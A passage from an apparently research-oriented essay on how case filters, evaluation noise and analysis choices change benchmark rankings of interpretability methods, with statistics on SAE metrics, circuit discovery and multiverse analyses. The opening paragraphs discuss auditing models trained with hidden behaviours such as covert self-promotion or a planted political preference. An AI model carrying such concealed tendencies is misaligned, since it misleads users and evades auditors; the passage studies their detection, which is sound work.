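A filter on the planted behaviour can also change what a benchmark tests. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model learns the behaviour faster than a comparison model, the model may have had a hidden tendency towards it.

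They considered 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B and set two thresholds in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it. The rate also had to exceed the original model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The method worked on all seven models that passed.

Because Kane and colleagues preregistered the thresholds, they couldn't choose models after seeing where the method worked. But the result still covers only models that met the thresholds. If the method had failed on all six rejected models, its success rate would have been 54% instead of 100%.

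The rejected behaviours include flattery, deferring to mistaken users, subtle self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russian interests. A model could have been rejected because its training instilled the behaviour too weakly, or because the original model already behaves that way, which seems plausible for flattery. In either case, a failed detection would be hard to interpret because the model might have no unusual tendency to find. This is a good reason to exclude such models when testing whether a method can work at all.

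Excluding subtle behaviours is a drawback because they are among those an auditor most needs help with. The two exclusion rules also both favour behaviours that switch on and off cleanly. Szablewski and colleagues drop models that reveal their behaviour on unrelated prompts, and Kane and colleagues drop models that don't show it strongly on relevant ones, so a mild tendency that appears everywhere could fail both tests. The 50% threshold alone would also reject all of Szablewski and colleagues' cake and Italian-food models, leaving only the submarine models.

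Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. A comment on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which should be at least as hard as any real case but needn't be realistic, from models that should resemble real cases but needn't be hard. Without further evidence, the seven models that passed aren't suitable for either purpose, because the filter selects for a clear behaviour. That makes a success easy to interpret but doesn't make the model hard or realistic.

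## When is a difference in rank larger than chance?

Two equally good methods almost never get exactly the same score. Chance puts one of them ahead, and a repeat of the comparison puts the other ahead about half the time. To tell such a swap from a real ranking reversal, we need to know how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. Chance enters in four main ways. (Evaluators' choices of analysis also move scores, but those are decisions, not chance.)

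| Source of variation | What differs | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Which inputs the makers happened to sample | Compare scores across cases or draw new ones |
| Evaluation seed | Random choices made during scoring | Score the same method again |
| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the training data | Train again from scratch |
| Checkpoint | The moment in training at which someone saved the network | Score several saved copies from one run |

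Measuring one source of noise does not measure the others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. If both models always give the same answers, their scores won't change when the test is repeated. But with another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's total would typically change by about five, so a two-question lead is very little evidence that the second model is better.

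In circuit discovery, the sampled cases also affect which circuit a method finds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, and got four different circuits. The circuits differed partly because EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs the same weight. A modified version, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changes in that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

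The same study found that a good circuit can get a very poor faithfulness score on a few prompts. Faithfulness divides by the full model's effect, so an error of 0.2 counts as 5% when that effect is 4 and as 200% when it is 0.1. If evaluators average these ratios over prompts, a few prompts with tiny effects can determine which method ranks first.

### Scoring one autoencoder five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Chanin helped create. All of SAEBench's metrics are proxies, because the true features are unknown. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few SAE features that best predict a label, and sae-probes is a newer version. In autointerp, one language model describes each feature, and another uses the description to predict when the feature is active. RAVEL tests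 whether changing features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

Chanin ran every metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation seed. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
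| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need if evaluators score each of them once. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With a known $\sigma$, the usual 95% threshold would be $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\,\sigma$. Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times that estimate. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

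$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For sae-probes, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. Two SAEs that score 0.800 and 0.805 could therefore differ by chance, but a gap of 0.010 would be large enough to rank them. For TPP, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the SAE's score of 0.094, so a rival would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 for the difference to exceed the threshold.

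Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3\,s$ for three runs each and $1.5\,s$ for five. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, apparently because a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ went missing.)

The thresholds don't always apply to other SAEs. For SCR with 500 features, the standard deviation was 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. The threshold would then be about 0.03 for the Llama SAE and 0.24 for the GPT-2 SAE, which is larger than the GPT-2 SAE's score of 0.222.

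A gap above the threshold shows that one trained SAE outscores another, but not that its training method is better, because a second SAE trained the same way would get a different score.

### Can the metrics separate similar autoencoders?

To measure that extra variation, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary contains smaller dictionaries that work on their own. The variants differed only in how many of these smaller sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, scored every run at nine checkpoints, and split the variation in each metric into three shares:

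| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 features | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| TPP, 100 features | 3% | 8% | 89% |

In simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 20%. Four of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how many of its features are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL disentangle, which measures how well an SAE separates facts.

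Even seven may be too many. The simulation treated all the scores as independent, but the nine checkpoints from one run are all affected by the same chance variation in training. With three runs per variant, that variation alone should give the variant a share about a third as large as the seed's. For SCR with 20 features, the expected share is about 23%, more than the 15% observed. For RAVEL disentangle, the expected share is about 9% and the observed share is 25%, but an F-test on the published shares gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. The evidence for the two sae-probes results is much stronger.

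For sae-probes, most of the noise comes from variation between checkpoints, so averaging over saved checkpoints would reduce it without new training. Reducing the noise in SCR with 20 features would require more training runs.

Picking the best checkpoint also inflates scores, just as picking the best layer does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in language-model training where developers chose checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. With that few questions, the margin of error near 50% accuracy is about 16 points either way. The peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points on 500 questions. The version of the training method that had looked best in its family stayed best, but its apparent margin did not hold up on the larger set.

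Some developers measure noise first and then drop tasks that are too noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation of scores within a training run. Across 465 language models and 30 benchmarks, this ratio predicted well whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied the same approach to the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and removed yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ. Dropping noisy benchmarks can leave a skill untested. The Olmo 3 team excluded one noisy coding benchmark from the average, although they considered what it measures relevant and unique.

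### Do the metrics agree with each other?

Chanin also compared how different metrics rank the same SAEs. Spearman's rho between pairs of metrics averaged 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

These averages cover many pairs of metrics, but each correlation is computed from only four SAEs, each trained once. The 0.08 average could mean that the metrics measure different qualities, or that most of them measure noise when SAEs are this similar. Given the results for training seeds, noise alone could explain much of the low correlation.

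### Why two metrics failed

A metric can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's quality could be measured by how closely its directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing with 16 features tracked this quality fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn. On the simplest tasks, though, it barely distinguished between SAEs, since nearly all of them scored above 0.99, including some that matched the true features much less closely than others.

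Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) did much worse. SCR starts with a classifier trained to predict profession from data in which profession and gender always coincide. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's gender bias disappears. TPP trains classifiers for several professions, removes the features that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'.

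SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.65 with 10 features removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 10 features had a correlation of about zero. On real activations, both scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if training made an SAE worse.

Chanin doesn't establish a single cause. SCR may fail at 500 because a good SAE keeps gender in a few features, so removing hundreds more mainly destroys other information. SCR is also sensitive to incidental settings. When Chanin trained SCR's classifier on batches of 64 examples instead of 16, the correlation with true quality dropped from 0.79 to 0.54.

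*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about reconstruction metrics, which are most of the metrics that could separate similar SAEs. On artificial data with a realistic mix of common and rare features, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones.

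### Five datasets or 113

Apart from reconstruction, sae-probes was the most reliable metric in the audit. It uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, while the older sparse probing metric uses five, by Chanin's count. If the noise were independent and equally large across datasets, going from five datasets to 113 would divide the standard deviation of the average by $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8.

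That comparison overstates the newer metric's advantage. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) splits the older metric's eight datasets into 36 yes-or-no tasks, while each of the newer metric's 113 datasets is a single yes-or-no task. The newer metric therefore has only about three times as many tasks, and the expected improvement is a factor of 1.8.

On the main SAE, the measured improvement was a factor of about 1.5 with five features and about 9 with one. The number of tasks could explain all of the five-feature improvement but only part of the one-feature improvement. On the Llama SAE, the two versions were equally noisy with one feature. Sae-probes also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in its classifiers, which the older version doesn't do, and Chanin didn't test this change separately from the change in the number of tasks. Running the new classifiers on the old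 36 tasks would show how much each change contributes.

The variety of tasks may matter more than their number. A training run may happen to learn a good feature for one profession and a poor one for another. These chance differences have a large effect when many tasks come from a few sources, but they should average out over more varied tasks. This would fit the drop in the training seed's share from 64% with sparse probing to 9% with sae-probes.

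### What random controls add

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and proposes running each method on networks with random weights as well. If the trained network's score is $T$ and $B$ randomised networks score $T_1, \dots, T_B$, then

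$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ at least as large as } T}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05.

In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They beat guessing at every layer, but did not reliably beat probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and remains after they pass through random layers.

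A test's control determines what the test can show. In an experiment on the locations of places, the control kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the randomised layers explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers did reliably better. Randomising the whole network would not have shown what the trained layers added to the word representations.

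Korznikov and colleagues built controls for SAEs by fixing some of the weights at random values, or keeping them close to those values, while the rest trained normally. The controls nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and scored slightly higher on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Chanin's controls involved no such partial training:

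| SAE | sae-probes | Autointerp | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, output directions shuffled | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Fully random SAEs did clearly worse on every metric, so the metrics respond to learning. But shuffling the output directions had no effect on sae-probes or autointerp. A ranking on those two metrics therefore doesn't measure how well an SAE learned its output directions, which are half of what it learns.

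The random SAE is also a baseline for judging how large a difference is. A sae-probes score of 0.881 is 0.381 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but only 0.136 above the random SAE's score. A lead of 0.01 between two SAEs is larger than the smallest reliable difference and equals about 7% of that 0.136 gap.

A different test is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), SAEs trained on networks with random weights got autointerp scores close to those for trained networks. A high score may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

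### Looking at the results before the end

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that evaluators fixed the number of cases in advance. If they check after every few hundred cases and stop once one method is ahead, they will declare a winner too often. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version adds and subtracts a margin of

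$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

after $n$ cases. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most 5%. The price is a wider margin. After 2,000 cases it is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the equivalent interval with a fixed number of cases.

Evaluators can get a tighter margin by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so evaluators can reject any value for which this happens. The remaining values form the interval, which shrinks faster when scores vary little because the gambler wins quickly against wrong values. Asiaee tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 that restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's behaviour. After 2,000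 cases, the simple margin was about 7 percentage points, too wide to separate any of the circuits, while the betting margin was about 0.5 points.

Asiaee also simulated an evaluator who checks the interval after every 10 cases and stops as soon as it excludes a chosen value. The 95% betting interval contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

These guarantees cover one comparison. Evaluators who pick the best of $K$ methods have to account for the greater chance that one wins by luck, most simply by dividing the permitted error probability by $K$. The intervals also apply only to the chosen metric and kind of intervention, and testing more cases won't correct a bad choice of either.

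### Checking a claimed reversal

For a claimed reversal to hold, A's lead under one choice and B's lead under the other both have to be larger than chance.

The first things to check are whether both methods were tested on the same cases and whether the results for each case are available. For example, A might pass 60 of 100 cases and B might pass 52. If A alone passes ten cases and B alone passes two, a 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. If A alone passes 24 and B alone passes 16, the interval runs from about −4 to 20. Readers can't tell these situations apart without the results for each case, because the published totals are the same in both.

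Pairing can make much smaller differences detectable. Wang estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to exceed chance if evaluators ignore the pairing, and by 8 points if they use it. If they also average over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Each lead should also have an interval around it, one entirely above zero and the other entirely below. Some of Asiaee's results on compressing a digit-recognition network show why both intervals matter. The score is how often the compressed network agrees with the original after the evaluators swap in activations from another image. Two of the methods reduce a layer from 512 units to 128, one by merging units and the other by dropping those whose activity varies least.

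| Chance of swapping each unit | Merging | Dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.956 | 0.917 |
| 50% | 0.483 | 0.493 |

The evidence supports the conclusion that merging loses its lead under heavier swapping, but not that dropping overtakes it. Merging's lead in the first row would be more than three standard errors even with only 1,000 cases per method. Dropping's lead in the second row, based on 5,000 cases, is only about one standard error if we ignore the pairing.

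Finally, a difference in rank is more credible if it repeats on new cases, with the methods, metric and predicted order fixed beforehand. Researchers often notice a reversal after making many comparisons, and the most striking of many noisy results tends to shrink when someone repeats the test. If the claim is about a way of training SAEs, the repeat also needs new training runs, because testing the same SAEs on new cases doesn't account for chance differences between runs.

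## How far do results move when many defensible choices vary at once?

Repeating a comparison on new cases guards against chance, but the repeat usually keeps the original prompt template, metric and replacement signals. If other choices would have been just as reasonable, the result may hold only for the combination tested. Changing one choice at a time doesn't show whether the result holds across combinations, because the effect of a metric, for example, can depend on the replacement signal.

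In psychology, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, in which researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, repeat the analysis for every combination and report the spread of results. For example, *Visualizing vastness* describes estimating the effect of gender on wages with many different sets of control variables. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommended the same approach for machine learning, where a reported improvement may come from a model's settings rather than the new idea.

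The number of combinations grows quickly, since five choices with three options each give 243. Someone also has to decide which options are reasonable, so a multiverse analysis has its own inclusion rule.

### One task, 15,840 combinations

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied this approach to circuit discovery for a legal reason. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and a circuit is weak evidence if a second competent analyst would report a contradictory one.

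The study covers IOI in GPT-2 and varies seven choices: the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the counterfactual inputs, the metric, the threshold a circuit must meet, the prompt template and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation. A fixed program turns each circuit into a short statement of its main location in the network and its size.

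The most common statement, at 41.1%, places a large circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, places a small one in the late layers. Mahale summarises the disagreement as a flip rate, which is the chance that two combinations picked at random disagree. If $N$ combinations produced a statement and $n_c$ of them produced statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}.$$

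Here it is 73.2%. It would be about 89% if all nine observed statements were equally common.

Fixing the metric lowers the rate to 59.4%, the largest drop from fixing any single choice. Fixing the kind of ablation lowers it only to 70.1%, and fixing the seed barely changes it.

### The results that dropped out

Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. A combination then produced a statement only if some circuit met a threshold defined relative to the metric. This removed more than half of the remaining combinations, very unevenly:

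| Metric | Kept | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the circuit, and sufficiency measures how much remains when they keep only the circuit. Each metric was meant to account for a quarter of the results, but comprehensiveness accounted for 52%.

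The imbalance also affects the 59.4% flip rate with the metric fixed. Every pair of combinations with the same metric counts equally in that rate, and about 77% of those pairs use comprehensiveness. The rate therefore mostly reflects comprehensiveness and is weak evidence of how stable the statements would be for someone who used the logit difference, as MIB does.

Mahale knew about the imbalance before fixing the analysis plan and reports it. A benchmark that averaged its surviving results without such a table would appear to weight four metrics equally, even though one metric mostly determined the ranking.

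### Circuit size and the random comparison

Some of the disagreement is only about circuit size. The flip rate falls to 27.1% when the statement mentions only the layers and the comparison is limited to circuits with the same number of connections.

Even this figure averages over small and large circuits, whose rates differ greatly. A nearly identical calculation that keeps circuit size in the statement gives a rate of 27.5%. Mahale's results for each size imply a rate of about 45% among circuits with up to 2,000 connections and zero among those with 5,000 or 10,000. The largest circuits probably agree because they include so much of the network.

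The comparison with random circuits also depended on how Mahale handled size. Statements about discovered circuits flipped more often than statements about random circuits of matching sizes when Mahale pooled all sizes, but less often when Mahale held size fixed.

| Circuits compared | Discovered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal sizes only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| 10 connections | 45.4% | 73.3% |
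| 200 connections | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 connections | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 connections | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every attention head and other component, so it always yields the same statement. Including these large circuits therefore makes the pooled random rate look low.

Comparing circuits of equal size is fairer, but the result still depends on the mix of sizes. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones at the five sizes up to 200 connections, but less stable from 500 to 2,000. Circuits with 10 connections make up 53% of the equal-size pairs, so they largely determine the average.

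Different circuits may carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found, so Mahale checked whether circuits succeed on the same prompts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was almost zero (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015), so they are not interchangeable. But the smallest circuits answered only about 51% of prompts correctly, and a third of the statements came from circuits with 10 connections. Some of the instability therefore comes from circuits that perform so poorly that few researchers would defend them.

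Mahale's study measures how unstable claims about one model and one task are, but it doesn't rank methods. A discovery method could find a different circuit under every combination of choices and still outperform the other methods under all of them.

### Thirteen methods in 288 rankings

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence on rankings. It reanalysed a medical benchmark that used 18 datasets to compare 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival.

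The team varied the datasets, the metric, the treatment of missing scores and the way of combining scores. They used either all 18 datasets or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients or those with few. With two metrics, four ways to treat missing scores and four ways to combine scores, this gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings.

Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second at best. Even the remaining method, which ignores all information about individual patients, reached third. Ten of the 13 came last or tied for last at least once.

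Nobody is likely to try 288 combinations to make a method look good, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who makes the four choices one at a time. Starting with the least conspicuous choice, this researcher keeps whichever option most helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed at most two changes.

The choice of metric and datasets affected the rankings most. Subsets at opposite extremes, such as datasets with many patients and datasets with few, tended to give the most different rankings, with the full collection in between. Rankings based on randomly drawn datasets varied more when fewer datasets were drawn. A rule such as "only datasets with enough patients" can therefore change the rankings a lot, even when it is well justified.

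These results come from one benchmark, and many of its methods had similar scores. Ranks don't show the size of a difference, so some changes in first place may be noise. The method that uses only clinical data was also first or second in about half of the combinations, so the rankings were far from arbitrary.

### Choosing settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how easily someone could manipulate a ranking of image explanations. They used pixel flipping to compare LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They varied the number of pixels removed at each step (three options), what replaced them (three) and whether to normalise the explanations (two). This gave 18 settings, all based on common practice.

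They then searched for settings that improved one method's score relative to the combined scores of the other two. These are the results on 500 chest X-rays, where lower scores are better:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (common settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

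Each method ranks first when the settings are chosen to favour it. LRP's fall from first to last is large, but saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only about 0.4 in the last two rows, which could be chance. But on ordinary photographs and pictures of clothing, saliency stayed first whichever method the search favoured.

However, the search may have missed some reversals because it favors settings where the two rival methods' combined score is poor, even if one of them still wins. On the clothing pictures, KernelSHAP's average rank over all 18 settings is so good that it must have come first in about a third of them.

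To make manipulation harder, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. For $M$ methods and a set of settings $A$, the Mean Resilience Rank of method $m$ is

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M},$$

where $R_m(a)$ is 0 if the method comes first under setting $a$ and $M-1$ if it comes last. With three methods, the result runs from 0 to 0.67.

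Across all four image collections, LRP scores 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the variation between settings. Saliency comes last on this measure, but it came first under the common settings on three of the four collections, so a team that used only those settings would probably have recommended it.

The measure still depends on which settings are in $A$. Two of the three ways to replace pixels use random noise and the third uses blurring, so noise counts twice as much as blurring. Wickstrøm and colleagues also point out that the calculation takes a lot of computation and that a method's rank depends on which other methods are compared.

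Changing the set of settings can change the order of the methods. Duan and colleagues combined rankings from 26 settings, and saliency came out just above LRP. The gap corresponds to saliency ranking higher in only about 54% of settings, so the disagreement with Wickstrøm and colleagues is slight. The individual rankings disagreed much more. Spearman's rho exceeded 0.8 in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

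### Methods tested by their own authors

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the data, rivals and metrics for its first test. This can help the method even if they manipulate nothing, because they know it better than its rivals and are more likely to look for a bug when it does badly. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) therefore called for studies whose main aim is not to introduce a new method and whose authors are reasonably neutral towards the methods they compare.

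*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined pairs of methods for cleaning up a type of genetic data. Each pair had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in a later paper by researchers who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the introducing papers, but only 64% of 77 comparisons in the later ones.

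The newer methods therefore seem better on average, but by less than their authors' papers suggest. The evidence is limited because the search for papers wasn't systematic, the person recording the results knew which papers were neutral, and the later comparisons weren't independent of one another.

SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, shows a similar pattern. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that proposed variants beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in their own papers. Independent studies found smaller gains when they used stronger classifiers and tuned the decision threshold.

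Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, ran a more direct test by applying each method's evaluation to its rival. PINSPlus and NEMO both group cancer patients by molecular data, and both papers counted the datasets on which the groups differed significantly in survival. On the 34 datasets from the PINSPlus paper, PINSPlus found such differences in 25 and NEMO in 16. On the ten from the NEMO paper, NEMO had the highest count of all the methods tested, while PINSPlus was among the three lowest.

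The two teams prepared the data differently, which seems to explain most of this reversal. The choice of cancers doesn't explain it, because all ten cancer types in the NEMO paper also appear in the PINSPlus paper, where PINSPlus succeeded on nine of them. Benchmarks that list the same datasets can therefore contain different cases.

The team also swapped the evaluations of two methods for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. One of them, SFMEB, came first in 13 of 15 simulated settings from its own paper and last in 17 of 24 from the other method's paper. Across both swaps, three of the four methods did worse on the rival's evaluation. The exception was NEMO, whose paper had taken its evaluation from an earlier comparison study, which left less room to adapt the evaluation to NEMO.

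Four methods are too few to show how common this is, and Nießl and colleagues don't accuse anyone of choosing data unfairly. A method can also do worse in a new evaluation because the evaluators have less experience with the method.

Nobody appears to have made a similar count for interpretability methods, though the same situation arises there. For example, MedFocus has the best overlap scores on the chest X-ray benchmark that its developers built. A team's method doesn't always win the team's own comparison, and ReFT-r1 lost to prompting on AxBench's steering task. Using an existing benchmark gives developers less freedom to choose favourable cases, but they can still adapt their method to it. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution on almost the same quantity that MIB scores.

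## Which practices make a ranking depend less on what was included?

A single average doesn't show which cases a method did well on, so readers can't work out how the ranking would change with a different mix of cases. Benchmark makers can fix much of this by publishing results they already have. Fixing the rest takes extra computation or help from outside the team.

### Scores by number of causes

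A benchmark can report separate scores for cases with one true cause, two true causes and so on. A reader who expects mostly one-cause problems can then pick method S from the earlier example, and a reader who expects five causes can pick D. The minimum number of causes set by the benchmark's makers no longer decides the winner for everyone, unless it removes a whole group of cases.

Breaking scores down by the number of causes in each case makes them noisier. If benchmark makers divide 1,000 cases into five equal groups, and scores vary as much within each group as they do overall, the standard error of each group's average is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times that of the full average. Makers also need to know how many causes each case has, which is possible when a circuit is built into the model but rarely in an ordinary language model. Nobody appears to have tested how often such a breakdown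 would change a benchmark's conclusions.

The evidence is better for keeping cases with no cause as a separate test of false positives. When Proszewska and colleagues did this with molecules, the method that ranked first on molecules with a cause fell far behind the others on molecules without one. Keeping these cases takes little extra work, but they need their own metric, so benchmark makers should report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

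### Discarded cases and thresholds

Benchmark makers can also publish a table of how many cases they dropped for each method and metric, which takes almost no work. In Mahale's table, one metric had lost 0.3% of its results and another 77.9%. Readers can tell from these counts whether the dropped cases could have reversed a lead, but not whether they did. To find out, evaluators have to score the methods on the dropped cases, which doesn't help if those cases have no reliable right answer.

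Repeating the ranking under several thresholds also takes little work if the benchmark's makers have kept the score for every case, because they only need to recalculate the averages. For example, whether Llama-3.1 qualifies for MIB's IOI results depends on how evaluators measure accuracy, but leaving out its IOI scores wouldn't change which version of EAP-IG has the better average CMD, because both versions score 0.01 there. Karvonen and colleagues ran a larger check by testing their tools on unfiltered claims, and their main result held too. But comparing thresholds can't show how methods perform on a kind of case that every threshold excludes.

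A benchmark could put all of this in one table. The numbers below are invented. "Dropped" cases are those a filter removed before testing, and an "empty answer" is one that names no cause. The first row shows the share of empty answers, and the other rows show F1 scores.

| Invented example | Kept | Dropped | Empty answers (A / B) | A | B | A's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cause | 200 | 0 | 182 / 124 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
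| One cause | 300 | 100 | 6 / 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Two to four causes | 300 | 60 | 3 / 0 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Five or more causes | 200 | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0.52 | 0.63 | −0.11 (−0.17 to −0.05) |
| All with at least one cause | 800 | 180 | 9 / 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| All with at least two causes | 500 | 80 | 3 / 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.02) |

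The two methods are about equal over all cases with a cause, and B leads clearly only if the makers require at least two causes. Even that lead might disappear without the filter, which dropped 80 of 580 such cases, or about 14%. In the worst case, dropping about 5% is enough to reverse a lead of 0.06.

### Fixing the rules in advance

If benchmark makers publish their inclusion rules before they see any results, they can't pick the rule that favours a particular method. Kane and colleagues did this when they screened their test models. In the simulation by Nießl and colleagues, eight of 13 methods could reach their best possible rank through a series of choices made after the results were known, which gives an idea of how much freedom this practice removes. The practice has little downside, since makers who discover a flaw in their plan can report both the planned and the corrected analysis.

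A rule fixed in advance can still favor one method. In the invented table, a minimum of two causes puts B first no matter when the makers chose it. Nobody seems to have compared rankings of interpretability methods with and without preregistration.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

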